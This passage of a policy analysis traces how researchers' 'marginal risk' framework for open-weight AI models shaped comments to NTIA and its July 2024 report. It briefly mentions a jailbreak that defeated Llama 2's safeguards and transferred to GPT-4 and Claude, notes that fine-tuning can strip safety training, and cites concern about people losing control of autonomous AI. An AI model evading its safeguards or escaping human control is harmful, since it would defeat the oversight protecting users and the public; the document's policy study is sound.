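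Meta did not always wait for evidence of harm before restricting its own models. It had limited access to Audiobox, a model that generates audio, to a small group of researchers, partly because people might use it to impersonate others. It had also withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. A company may reasonably act on less evidence than a government, since a government's rule binds everyone and a company can still release its model later. But if the government waits for evidence, the developer decides whether to release the model, and it gains from a release while suffering little of the harm from misuse.

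GitHub (2024) cited the paper twice and concluded that the evidence of marginal risk "does not substantiate government restrictions". This was firmer than the joint comment, whose signatories thought there was too little evidence for a decisive recommendation. GitHub thought open weights added no risk of reckless use, such as relying on a biased model to make decisions about people, but accepted that they added some risk of deliberate misuse. It thought this added risk came mainly from individuals and small groups, because states can train powerful models themselves.

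Citing the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, GitHub wrote in one passage that people should judge open models against "other AI models". The paper's baseline was a world without open models. If GitHub's baseline includes earlier open models, small increases in risk could add up unnoticed. GitHub may not have intended this, since elsewhere it named closed models, books and internet search as the baseline.

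Hugging Face, which hosts models, cited the paper for the point that analysts should also compare AI with other technology. It then offered its own test for when open weights could be riskier than access through an API. Three things would have to be true:

- The wrongdoer needs to fine-tune the model in ways the API does not allow.
- Software can easily recognise the harmful output as harmful.
- The API's safeguards withstand simple attempts to get around them.

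This test is quicker to apply than the researchers' six steps and gives similar answers for their two examples. Someone making sexual images of a particular person may need to fine-tune a model on pictures of that person, and a filter can often detect the result. Malicious and legitimate computer code can look alike, so a closed developer has less of an advantage there. On the third condition, Hugging Face cited fake nude images of Taylor Swift as a case where people had evaded moderation.

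Microsoft (2024) also recommended assessing marginal risk. It cited RAND's study of biological weapons when explaining the idea, and the researchers' December brief for a different point, that availability comes in degrees. It wanted voluntary guidance for most risks, but thought some chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers could be so severe that the number of people with access would hardly matter. For those, it suggested that regulators define dangerous capabilities, which could then trigger export restrictions or the licensing that the researchers had opposed.

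According to the Open Source Initiative, Databricks told NTIA that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed their marginal risks, even for the most advanced ones. Databricks had just announced a large open model of its own.

### A proposal to slow some releases down

In the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce* (2024), 23 experts quoted the paper's definition of marginal risk but gave more cautious advice. The group included Alondra Nelson and Rishi Bommasani, who had both co-written the paper. It also included Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who had both warned of catastrophic risks from AI.

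The working group wanted analysts to consider unforeseen uses and the full range of release options between fully open and fully closed. The researchers' framework covered only known risks, and they had divided models into just two kinds for simplicity. The group worried about emergent risks, which are dangerous abilities discovered only after a model's release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

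It proposed "precautionary friction", meaning short delays and tests in proportion to the risk, without wholesale restrictions. It suggested two ways to do this. In a staged release, a developer gives access to more people over time, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. With structured access, the developer or a host keeps the weights on its own machines but lets approved people do more than ordinary customers can. For example, an outside researcher might fine-tune a closed model in a controlled setting without receiving a copy.

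Structured access could support much of the safety research that the joint comment's signatories valued, and the host could withdraw access if someone found a new danger. It would be less useful to a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own computers, or to a start-up that does not want to depend on a competitor. The working group acknowledged that such schemes might be slow and that nobody had settled who should pay for them. It proposed voluntary trials and wanted policy to favour openness overall.

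The group also asked for "mandated developer disclosure" and a shared database of flaws in AI systems, like the one that exists for software, so that developers of similar models could check their own. Nelson, Bommasani and Marietje Schaake signed both this comment and the joint comment, dated the same day. In the joint comment, they asked only that policymakers consider disclosure requirements. The two positions are compatible, but the larger and more varied group gave NTIA firmer advice.

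### The same people in several places

Sixteen of the joint comment's 21 signatories also co-wrote the paper. The paper's co-authors from Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and CDT did not sign the joint comment, but all four organisations sent NTIA comments that cited the paper.

| Comment or letter | Source for marginal risk | Authors of the paper among its signatories or the organisation's staff |
|---|---|---|
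| Civil society letter | The paper | Henderson, Ho, Kapoor, Klyman, Liang, Narayanan, Pineau and Song; also staff of CDT, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative, which signed as organisations |
| AI Policy and Governance Working Group | The paper | Bogen, Bommasani and Nelson |
| CDT | The paper | Bankston and Bogen |
| Meta | The paper | Pineau |
| GitHub | The paper | Cihon |
| Hugging Face | The paper, for the comparison with non-AI systems | Jernite |
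| Trivedi and Meysenburg | Davidson's speech | None |
| Microsoft | RAND's study, as an example | None, but Microsoft owns GitHub |

Six of the eight documents cited the paper for this argument, and each of the six had one of the paper's authors among its signatories or staff. The other two had no such connection and used other sources when they introduced the idea. Eight documents are a small part of the 332, so this pattern may not hold for the rest. Still, NTIA could not treat each of the eight as a separate judgement that the framework was sound, because in several cases an author's employer or colleagues were recommending the author's own work.

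In their footnotes, Meta and GitHub each credited the paper to Kapoor and Stanford's CRFM, without saying that one of its own employees was a co-author. That is normal for a footnote, and the paper lists every author's employer on its first page, but NTIA staff reading in a hurry could easily have missed the companies' part in the research. Similarly, Joelle Pineau signed the civil society letter as an academic at McGill University, and the letter does not mention her job at Meta.

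Kapoor and colleagues stated that their views did not necessarily reflect their employers' positions, and the signatories of the joint comment said they were writing in a personal capacity. These disclaimers make clear whose opinions the documents contain, but they do not rule out influence on the conclusions from people with a stake in openness.

The paper's content is better evidence on that. The researchers found considerable marginal risk from open image generators, which an industry advocate might have played down. They also asked developers of open models to say which safety practices they follow and which they leave to the businesses that build on their models, which would mean more work for Meta and other open developers. But they also wanted policymakers to justify any heavy burden on open developers, which suited those companies well.

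The overlap also has an innocent explanation. The researchers had deliberately brought people who build and host models into their project, and those people naturally cited the result. A co-author can also later persuade an employer to adopt a paper's method because the method is good. But the overlap means the number of comments mentioning marginal risk overstates how many people had reached the idea independently.

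### The case for more caution

In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) set out the risks of open release in more detail than most. Caleb Withers, who worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank on defence and foreign policy, accepted that open weights help researchers and let customers run models on their own machines. But he argued that the comparison with open-source software fails on security. Publishing ordinary code helps people find and fix flaws that put its users at risk, but with a powerful AI model the risk may come from the users themselves.

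A central point in his argument was that open developers cannot recall copies of a model after releasing it. Safety training mostly leaves a model's underlying abilities in place, and someone may find a new technique that brings out a dangerous ability long after release.

Withers also explained that tests before release could underestimate the danger, because fine-tuning can add abilities as well as remove safeguards. AI models were not yet good at sophisticated hacking, he wrote, partly because little of the most useful training material was public. A hostile state might have its own collection of attack code, and fine-tuning an open model on it could produce a far more dangerous model than the one the developer had tested. The researchers did ask analysts, in their first step, to consider an attacker's resources, but analysts could only guess what secret data a state has.

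His other main concern was China. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips partly to stop China from training powerful models, but a Chinese laboratory that downloads an American model gets the benefit of that training without the chips. Trivedi and Meysenburg thought people overstated this threat, because hostile governments could train their own models and would distrust American ones. As evidence that Chinese laboratories were less wary, Withers noted that leading ones had already used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models that performed about as well. But a laboratory can copy a published design without the weights, so restricting weights alone would not have prevented all of this.

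Withers suggested encouraging the release of models at or slightly above the level of China's and discouraging the release of the most advanced American ones, but he did not call for a ban. His proposal also relies on a judgement about marginal risk, with Chinese models as the baseline. Like the researchers, he wanted claims about openness tested empirically where possible.

The commenters also disagreed about how far open models would lag behind closed ones, a question the joint comment left unanswered. Withers expected the gap to grow, because he thought training costs would pass $1 billion within a few years and because leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. Mistral, a French company known for open models, had just kept the weights of its most powerful model private. Meta expected open models to match and then exceed closed ones. Hugging Face pointed out that open developers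 had produced comparable alternatives to all recent prominent closed models, and that Databricks had reportedly trained a competitive open model for $10 million.

Meta's forecast was good news for people who use open models, but it made the researchers' advice to wait for evidence riskier to follow. If open models are years behind closed ones, the government can watch closed models for the first signs of a new danger and act before anyone publishes weights with the same ability. It has little time to respond if they are only months behind.

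OpenAI (2024), the best-known developer of closed models, began its comment with the conciliatory statement that there are "many paths to safe and beneficial AI". The Center for AI Policy, which had endorsed licences for models like GPT-4, also wrote to NTIA, as did the Future of Life Institute and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Future Society asked the government to set risk categories and thresholds, and to require precautions based on a model's test results. But according to the Open Source Initiative, it also feared that overly strict rules would leave the market to a few companies.

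The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, raised a danger that the marginal-risk framework leaves out. MIRI (2024) told NTIA that it was most concerned about powerful autonomous AI systems, particularly about people losing control of them. Kapoor and colleagues had set such scenarios aside as speculative. Comparing such a system with web search would make little sense. People might lose control of a closed model too, but its developer could at least try to shut it down if it noticed the problem in time. The developer of an open model would have to persuade everyone who had a copy to shut it down.

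## What did the government's July 2024 report take from the researchers?

On 30 July 2024, four months after the comment deadline, the Commerce Department published its report to the president on open weights, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to watch the risks and prepare to act on them. It analysed those risks as marginal risks, much as the Stanford and Princeton researchers had proposed. But its test for marginal risk was stricter than theirs, and it described in more detail what the government might do if the risks grew.

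### What NTIA concluded

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the weights of large models, continuing to evaluate models while building the government's ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose the second but took a little from the third by suggesting subsidies for open models. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also thought a ban would make better evidence harder to get, because researchers and regulators would have fewer models to study.

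NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. In an endnote, it named Google's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a possible exception. It thought later models might be more dangerous, especially if developers trained them on confidential data.

The agency was unsure how much open weights helped hackers. It thought phishing and similar tricks might be the most significant near-term risk, based on an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Kapoor and colleagues had used phishing as an example of how existing defences could keep the marginal risk small.

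NTIA also wrote several pages about foreign rivals, which the joint comment did not discuss. It feared that "countries of concern" would use American models for military and intelligence work and so get around US controls on advanced chips. It cited a comment from the Center for a New American Security, the think tank where Caleb Withers worked, on Chinese laboratories that had copied the design of Meta's Llama models. But it added that nobody knew how much open American models helped these countries, and that restrictions might lead other nations to build on a competitor's models.

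The report was inconsistent about political deepfakes. NTIA first wrote that open models had introduced marginal risk to democratic processes, then that they might not make the problem much worse, because people could already make deepfakes with closed models. Its main American example was a fake recording of President Biden that discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. Someone had made the recording with a closed voice-cloning model, so it is poor evidence of a risk from open weights.

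NTIA expected open weights to help research, cyber defence and competition among companies that build products on the models. It did not expect open weights to change the market for the most advanced models, where few could afford the computing power. Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while planners had requested $2.6 billion over six years for a national computing resource for researchers. NTIA also warned that open weights could make the industry look more competitive than it was.

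NTIA gave only one endnote to the danger that most concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was people losing control of AI systems. NTIA called this danger "as-yet speculative" and wrote that it could not yet discuss the subject meaningfully, although the executive order had included evading human control among its three examples of a serious risk. Kapoor and colleagues had also set such scenarios aside.

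### Collect, evaluate and act

NTIA recommended a three-stage cycle. In the first stage, the government would collect evidence by standardising audits and tests of foundation models, doing its own research, and paying for research by others. It would also keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would choose something to measure, set a threshold and work out in advance what they might do if the measurement crossed it.

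Much of this evidence would come from closed models. The agency expected open models to match the best closed ones within months or years, so a dangerous ability in a closed model would be an early warning. It wanted the government to encourage audits of some closed models, and to require them where it had the legal authority. It also wanted outside researchers to have access to some closed models, and officials to decide which large models developers should test before publishing the weights. The Stanford and Princeton researchers had asked for much the same in their June 2023 filing, but not in the joint comment.

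In the second stage, officials would compare the measurements with the thresholds. They would also track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. Commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half. Stability AI thought it was shrinking, because open models had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

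In the third stage, the government would act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It might require a licence before release, limit public access to the developer's servers, or bar public access altogether. It might instead leave the model unrestricted and address the risks in other ways, such as by restricting dangerous materials.

NTIA worked through one example in an appendix, the risk that AI models would let more people build a weapon. Officials would measure how much training a person needs to build it with a model's help, and how easily that person can get the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon with materials from an unregulated supplier, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it took a specialised doctorate and the supplier was already heavily regulated, they would do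 nothing. If an average person could build it even though the supplier was heavily regulated, the only response in the example is to restrict models.

NTIA meant the example to show the method, not to set policy. In December 2023 the researchers had called for early warning indicators without explaining what a government should do when one showed danger. The example addresses that gap, since NTIA wanted officials to plan their response beforehand. NTIA also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks, so the plan depended on hiring and money that the agency did not control.

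### A stricter test for marginal risk

NTIA's definition of marginal risk is very similar to the one in the joint comment, which Stanford HAI published. The signatories compared open models with closed ones and "preexisting technologies like search engines". NTIA compared them with closed ones and "other technologies more generally", and covered benefits as well as risks. The agency then set three conditions that a risk or benefit must meet to count as marginal:

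1. It differs in size between open and closed models.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, including smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future open models, over and above those whose weights are already public.

| Element of the test | The researchers | NTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with closed models | Yes | Yes |
| Compare with technology such as web search | Yes | Yes |
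| Compare with smaller AI models | No | Yes |
| Compare with open models already released | No | Yes |
| Apply the same test to benefits | No | Yes |

The researchers' framework tested only risks. NTIA corrected this imbalance by testing benefits too, as the last row shows. If a closed model would help a scientist just as much as an open one, NTIA does not count that help in favour of open weights.

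The third condition matters because nobody can recall published weights. If five open models can already help someone write a convincing scam, restricting a sixth will not remove them. NTIA therefore thought the condition mattered most for policies that restrict weights. The condition is sensible for a decision about one release.

But it also makes it easier for small increases in risk to add up. If each new open model raises an amateur's chance of carrying out some attack by two percentage points, five releases raise it by ten. Kapoor and colleagues avoided this problem, at least in theory, by first describing the world without any open models. NTIA's thresholds protect against it in a different way. In the weapons example, officials would ask who can build a weapon with AI, not how much the newest model added to that ability, so a series of small increases would eventually cross the threshold.

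NTIA also warned that low marginal risk does not make a model safe. An open model adds little marginal risk if a closed model is equally dangerous, and that was a reason not to treat open models more strictly than closed ones. But the agency wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that the government should manage the risks of both kinds. The joint comment contains no such warning, though its signatories did want research on the risks of closed models too.

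### The clearest harms came from small models

NTIA found the clearest marginal risk in non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as the researchers had, and for much the same reasons. It added that before AI image generators, most computer-made CSAM was unrealistic, such as anime-style images.

The image generators behind this harm were too small to meet the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. NTIA treated 10 billion parameters as the cutoff. Its main example, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million, and the planned versions of Stable Diffusion 3 ranged from 800 million to 8 billion. The agency knew of no open text-to-image model above the cutoff, and acknowledged that its discussion of harms to society extrapolated from smaller models.

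NTIA's conclusion about these images is hard to reconcile with its second condition, which says that a risk small models pose just as much as large ones does not count as marginal. NTIA wrote that using open models to make the images increased marginal risk over both closed models and existing technology. That is reasonable under the researchers' definition, which has no cutoff for size, but NTIA's own definition would require evidence that larger models make the problem worse.

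The mismatch also means that a rule for models above 10 billion parameters would not affect the models people were using to make abusive images, as NTIA pointed out in its list of arguments against restrictions. Bommasani and colleagues had made a similar argument about licensing in their December 2023 brief, though NTIA did not cite them for it.

A model's size was becoming a worse guide to its ability. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, released after the executive order, beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests. NTIA recommended that the government consider ten or more factors when deciding which models to watch, including the training data, the number of people affected and the model's performance on particular tasks. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a larger group of experts that included Bommasani, had given similar advice. It cited Stable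 Diffusion 2 as a model that took relatively little computing power to train but whose risks the government should not overlook.

### How the joint comment's requests fared

| Request in the joint comment | What NTIA did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put marginal risk at the centre and have agencies assess it | Used it throughout, and recommended that the government assess it for particular sectors and uses | Adopted |
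| Use the researchers' five-part framework | Set its own three conditions, and considered existing defences only in places | Partly adopted |
| Make no decisive recommendation without more evidence | Advised against restrictions for now and did not rule them out later | Adopted |
| Fund research on open and closed models | Recommended grants, computing power for researchers, and government research | Adopted |
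| Consider disclosure requirements | Recommended audits and disclosure, compulsory where appropriate | Adopted in a stronger form |
| Use marginal-risk assessments in procurement | Made no such recommendation | Ignored |
| Strengthen downstream defences and trace how people use models | Listed possible defences and wanted more information on downstream use, but kept restrictions on weights as an option | Mostly adopted |
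| Avoid heavier burdens on open developers | Warned against unduly strict rules, but its recommendations do not mention liability | Partly adopted |
| Amplify the benefits of open models | Suggested subsidies and research on how to make open models benefit people | Adopted |

Most of the joint comment's requests that NTIA adopted were broad, so the table may overstate the comment's influence. An agency that finds the evidence too thin will naturally recommend more research, whoever suggests it. The more specific proposals were less successful. NTIA did not take up the request on procurement, and mentioned procurement rules only as one way the government could promote openness. It also did not adopt a related suggestion from the AI Policy and Governance Working Group that AI systems bought by the government should undergo independent evaluation.

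NTIA also did not answer the researchers' warning about liability. It explained that developers who publish weights give up control over what users do, which was the basis of the warning, but did not say who should pay for harm those users caused. It postponed the question of how regulation should apply to the different companies in the AI supply chain.

NTIA's position on evidence was close to the joint comment's, but not the same. The comment's signatories wanted "substantial empirical evidence" before the government imposed substantive requirements on developers. NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before the government restricted access to models. It was more willing to require audits and disclosure, because it saw them partly as a way to get that evidence.

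The joint comment also has no equivalent of the central part of NTIA's plan, which gives each risk an indicator, a threshold and a set of responses. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group came closer by advising the government to separate four things: what it cares about, how it measures that, the value that triggers action, and the action itself. For example, officials might care about a model's computing resources, measure the number of operations, set the value at 10<sup>26</sup>, and require the developer to disclose information above it. The Working Group cited an earlier paper by Bommasani for this distinction. NTIA cited neither the Working Group nor the paper when it described its thresholds, so the resemblance only suggests influence.

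### When evidence might come too late

NTIA accepted the main objection to waiting for evidence, which is that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might come only after people have the weights. Most research on what models can do covers models that developers have already released, so it gives little help in predicting what the next ones can do. The researchers had acknowledged this problem, but NTIA built its recommendations around it.

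Watching closed models for early signs of danger works only if they are more advanced than open ones. For some biological tools, officials may not have a more advanced closed model to watch. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, told NTIA that most AI tools for biological design were open models from academic laboratories.

Fine-tuning causes another difficulty. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reported that less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a family of viruses that infect humans. To the Center, this suggested that a developer's decision not to give a model dangerous abilities is "far from final". Evo has only about 7 billion parameters, so it fell outside the executive order's definition. NTIA quoted the example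 and wrote that officials should consider sufficiently capable biological tools of any size.

Because the evidence might arrive late, NTIA wanted the government to keep every option available, including licensing, which Bommasani and colleagues had argued against in the brief. NTIA thought existing export law might already allow some restrictions. But it also warned that restrictions could hold back safety research and push talent abroad, and that they would do little if other countries kept releasing similar models. Some commenters also thought the First Amendment might protect the publication of weights. The joint comment had not asked NTIA to rule out restrictions, so NTIA differed from the researchers mainly in emphasis. The comment's signatories wrote mostly about the harm that acting too soon could do, while NTIA also planned in case the government had to act quickly.

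### What the citations show

NTIA's 286 endnotes show which of the researchers' documents its staff used, and for what. They cite the paper on societal impact directly in 14 endnotes:

| What NTIA cited the paper for | Endnotes |
|---|---|
| The definition of marginal risk and the framework | 30, 90 |
| NCII and CSAM | 100, 107 |
| Cyberattacks | 63, 64 |
| Disinformation | 124 |
| Benefits for competition and research | 163, 185, 189, 192, 198 |
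| Limits on those benefits | 202, 203 |

NTIA cited the joint comment in three endnotes (30, 181 and 233) and the December 2023 brief in one (23). The paper, comment and brief together appear in 17 endnotes, counting endnote 30 only once, or about 6% of the total. NTIA also quoted the paper once through another organisation's comment. The paper was more useful to NTIA than the five-page joint comment, which the researchers wrote specifically for the agency. NTIA cited the comment from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) in 12 endnotes.

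A few of these citations support important steps in NTIA's argument. In endnote 90, NTIA quoted the paper's definition of marginal risk as the basis for its whole discussion of harms to society. In endnote 107, it cited only the paper for its conclusion that open models had increased the marginal risk of NCII and CSAM. But NTIA described the paper's discussion in that endnote as specific to NCII, and Kapoor and colleagues had called that analysis preliminary. NTIA had stronger evidence on CSAM from David Thiel and colleagues, whose work it cited nearby.

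The paper also supported some of NTIA's doubts about other risks. NTIA cited only this paper when it said that hackers may not think it worth the effort to update their methods with open models. On disinformation, the agency wrote that "some researchers" thought production cost was not propagandists' main obstacle, citing an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan. It then wrote that "some are skeptical" that a greater volume would overwhelm the platforms, citing the paper that both of them co-wrote. A reader who did not check the endnotes could take these for two independent groups.

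Most of NTIA's citations about benefits are routine. For example, it cited the paper for the claim that open weights let academics without large budgets contribute to AI research, but many commenters had written much the same. It made more distinctive use of the researchers' concessions, quoting their points that open developers lack the user feedback that closed ones get, and that heavy customisation reduces economies of scale. It also quoted the joint comment's concession that open models would probably not reduce concentration in computing and specialised hardware.

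NTIA did not cite the researchers on biological weapons, the subject on which they had criticised earlier work most sharply. It relied mainly on the RAND study that they had also used. Nor did it cite the paper, the brief or the joint comment in its recommendations, though this means little because it cited few comments of any kind in that part of the report. The only work by any of the researchers that it cited there is Narayanan and Kapoor's March 2024 post, *AI safety is not a model property*. NTIA cited the post twice, both times for the idea that the government might do better to act downstream of the weights.

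NTIA directly cited Seger and colleagues, who had written more cautiously about open release, in only three endnotes. All three are in the opening discussion of risks to public safety and support basic points about why open models are different. Users can remove the safeguards, the protections that closed developers use do not work reliably on open models, and people can use open models to find attacks that also work on closed ones. NTIA's example of the last was a trick that got past the safeguards of Llama 2 and also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. A fourth endnote quotes a trade group that had cited Seger and colleagues in support of the benefits of openness. NTIA took much of its method and several of its doubts from Kapoor and colleagues, but it also accepted an important part of the case for caution.

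NTIA also changed how it used one study. In its February request for comment, it had cited the work of Zou and colleagues on such attacks as evidence of a danger. In the July report, it cited the same study twice in passages on the benefits of open weights for research, which is how Kapoor and colleagues had classified it. NTIA kept the warning but cited Seger and colleagues for it instead.

### A quotation under the wrong name

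NTIA's report says commenters "generally agreed" with analysing marginal risks and benefits, and endnote 30 supports this with quotations from 17 named comments. The first quotation, which NTIA attributes to the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, is four sentences long and matches word for word the second point of the joint comment that Stanford HAI published. The passage is a request for NTIA to have agencies assess marginal risk, fund research on it and use it in procurement.

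The comment that the AI Policy and Governance Working Group published contains none of these sentences, though it does contain the passages that NTIA quoted from the Working Group in two other endnotes (149 and 256). The two groups therefore do not seem to have shared the text. Unless the Working Group removed the sentences after filing its comment, NTIA's staff attributed the quotation to the wrong group. Bommasani, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake signed both comments, which may have contributed to the confusion.

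The mistake hides part of the researchers' contribution to the report. The first two quotations in the endnote both come from the joint comment, but only the second appears under Bommasani's name. As a result, the endnote names 17 comments but quotes only 16. The mistake also misrepresents the Working Group, which had accepted the idea of marginal risk only with qualifications. Instead of those qualifications, NTIA printed a request that the group had not made.

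## Would the report have said the same without them?

The Stanford and Princeton researchers could have influenced NTIA's report by supplying its vocabulary, supplying its evidence, or changing the agency's decision. The 17 endnotes citing their work are good evidence about NTIA's vocabulary and sources, but they reveal little about why the agency decided against restrictions.

Each claim needs different proof. If the vocabulary came from the researchers, officials should have started using it only after the researchers did. If the evidence came from them, some of NTIA's findings should be hard to support without their work. Proving that they changed the decision would require something from inside the government, such as an early draft that recommended restrictions or an official who remembered changing course after reading the paper. Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, gave no such account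 in his interviews about the report.

The report's citations can't show whether the researchers changed its conclusions. An agency that had already decided not to restrict open weights would still look for respectable research to cite, so its endnotes would look much like those of an agency the research had persuaded. Dates are more useful, because the researchers can't have caused a view that officials held before hearing from them.

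### What Davidson said, and when

Davidson spoke about open models on the day the researchers published their December brief, again six days before the date of their joint comment, and again on the day NTIA released its report.

| Date | Davidson's position | What the researchers had published |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | Policy should promote both safety and broad access | The June 2023 filing; the brief came out the same day |
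| 21 March 2024 | NTIA should look at the marginal risks and benefits of open weights | The brief and the February paper |
| 30 July 2024 | The government could not yet measure marginal risk precisely, so it should monitor | The brief, the paper and the joint comment |

In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models*, Davidson (2023) repeated a venture capitalist's warning that "You don't open source the Manhattan Project", but thought this might be extreme. He said closed systems had sometimes held back experimentation, and the debate did not need to be "either-or". NTIA's recommendations would try to get the most value from open-source AI while minimising the harm.

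Davidson said in Axios' *Biden team wades into open source AI controversy* (2023), published the same day, that NTIA was not trying to prejudge the question. He was also more concerned about present harms, such as bias and weak security, than about AI destroying humanity. NTIA later gave the loss of human control only one endnote. The researchers had also set such scenarios aside, but Davidson's priorities are enough to explain why NTIA said so little about them.

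Davidson was therefore looking for a way to keep access broad before he could have studied the brief. He may have heard the researchers' arguments earlier, since they had written to NTIA in June and he told Axios that the agency had been talking to "thoughtful people" who saw room for nuance. But he already favored broad access by then, so neither the brief nor anything the researchers wrote later converted him to that position.

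The vocabulary might have been different without them. Davidson did not use the word "marginal" in his December speech or propose comparing open models with closed ones. On 21 March, in *National Security and Open Weight Models*, he said that NTIA had "already learned" the importance of marginal risks and benefits (Davidson, 2024). The researchers published the brief and the paper between these two speeches, which is consistent with his having got the term from them.

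This evidence also fits other explanations. RAND and OpenAI had made a similar comparison in their January studies of biological weapons. "Marginal" is also an ordinary word in economics, and Davidson did not say who had taught NTIA to use it. The published paper can't be the source of the comparison itself, because NTIA had asked for that comparison six days before the paper was published.

In its final report, NTIA explained that it took this approach because the president had asked about open-weight models specifically, so it had to separate the policies those models needed from policies for AI in general. Any careful analyst would have had to make a similar comparison. The researchers probably gave NTIA the name and a ready definition, which it cited, but the agency would probably have found the idea without them.

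### Did the idea of marginal risk affect the decision?

The best evidence that the idea of marginal risk shaped the report comes from Davidson. In Axios' *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024), he acknowledged that some people thought the risks were very high, but said the government still had no precise way to measure marginal risk. He gave this as the reason for NTIA's "monitor, but not mandate approach".

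Here the researchers' central concept is part of NTIA's stated reason for its decision. NTIA asked how much harm openness added, and for most kinds of misuse it had little evidence either way. If it had asked only how much harm people could do with open models, it could have pointed to scams, malware and abusive images.

Uncertainty about the risk could also have supported a more cautious policy. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group accepted the idea of marginal risk but still wanted short delays before some releases, partly because nobody could be sure what a model would turn out to do. To decide against restricting the weights because the risk could not be measured, NTIA also had to put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions. The researchers had argued for that, but NTIA may not have needed persuading, since it already hoped to keep access broad.

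NTIA's staff had also begun thinking about monitoring before the comments were due. Travis Hall, who oversaw work on the report, joined a panel after Davidson's March speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In CSIS's transcript of the event, *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy* (2024), Hall asked commenters for a comparison with a baseline, so that NTIA could set aside risks that closed systems also pose. He also asked for advice on what the government should do, including which capabilities should worry it, what it could monitor and what the "potential triggers" for action might be.

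The joint comment gave NTIA a lot of the first but little of the second. The report's eventual plan, with its indicators, thresholds and prepared responses, looks more like Hall's questions than like anything in the joint comment. NTIA still had to work out the details, with help from other commenters, but the outline seems to have come from its own staff.

Hall also worried that strict liability rules abroad could have a "chilling effect" on the benefits of open weights. The researchers had given a similar warning in similar language in December. However, lawyers use the phrase all the time, and NTIA made no recommendation on liability in its report.

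### Evidence from other sources

NTIA could have replaced most of the evidence it took from the researchers, since it had other sources on biological weapons, phishing and child sexual abuse material. The main exception was non-consensual intimate imagery, where it based its conclusion about marginal risk only on their paper. Without the paper, NTIA could still have shown that people were using open models to make such images, but it would have needed another source to compare open models with closed models and older tools.

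Part of NTIA's cybersecurity analysis closely resembles the work of another federal agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had also answered the request for comment. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, by CISA officials Cable and Black, divides harms by whether the person or company running the model wants them. A criminal who makes non-consensual intimate imagery intends the harm, while a power company whose AI system has a security flaw does not. Cable and Black wrote that protection against unwanted harms is "more readily possible" because whoever runs the model wants it to work safely.

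NTIA made the same distinction in its report, also began the point with "promisingly", and also called prevention "more readily possible". It then recommended CISA's guidance on building security into software from the start. Short of a quotation, shared wording like this is about the strongest textual evidence of influence there is. It shows that CISA shaped a passage of the report, but it doesn't prove that CISA changed the decision, just as the endnotes don't prove that the researchers did.

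### Other reasons to favour openness

NTIA itself traced its "cautious yet optimistic" path to the government's longstanding support for wide access to digital technology. It also noted that the government had tended to leave new technologies largely alone. In July, Davidson compared open models to open-source software, which people had come to see as safer because many users could look for bugs.

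This tradition is a strong rival explanation because it is much older than the researchers' work. But federal tradition also includes strict controls on exports with military uses, and the Biden administration was already restricting advanced chips. The choice of agency may have mattered as much as the tradition, since a defence or intelligence agency might have weighed the same comments differently. Hall told the CSIS audience that NTIA's mission is a thriving digital economy for researchers, non-profits and "excited tinkerers" as well as companies, and he thought this was why the White House had given it the assignment.

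Industry pressure is harder to assess. *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (O'Brien, 2024) described a split between OpenAI, which advocated closed models to guard against misuse, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had lobbied for openness. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, IBM had also urged NTIA to support open weights and welcomed the result. Large companies disagreed, so pressure from industry as a whole can't explain why NTIA favoured openness, but pressure from Meta and its allies might. That pressure can't be fully separated from the researchers' influence, because Meta and others cited the researchers' paper when they wrote to NTIA.

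Politics also favored open models. O'Brien noted that JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, strongly supported open-source AI, and Davidson told Axios that NTIA's approach had support in both parties. Support continued after President Trump revoked the order that had led to the report. In September 2025 the Justice Department's antitrust chief, Gail Slater, said open models remove a significant barrier for start-ups, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). By then officials could have read both the researchers' work and NTIA's report, so this later support is only weak evidence of what would have happened without the researchers.

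### What other agencies thought

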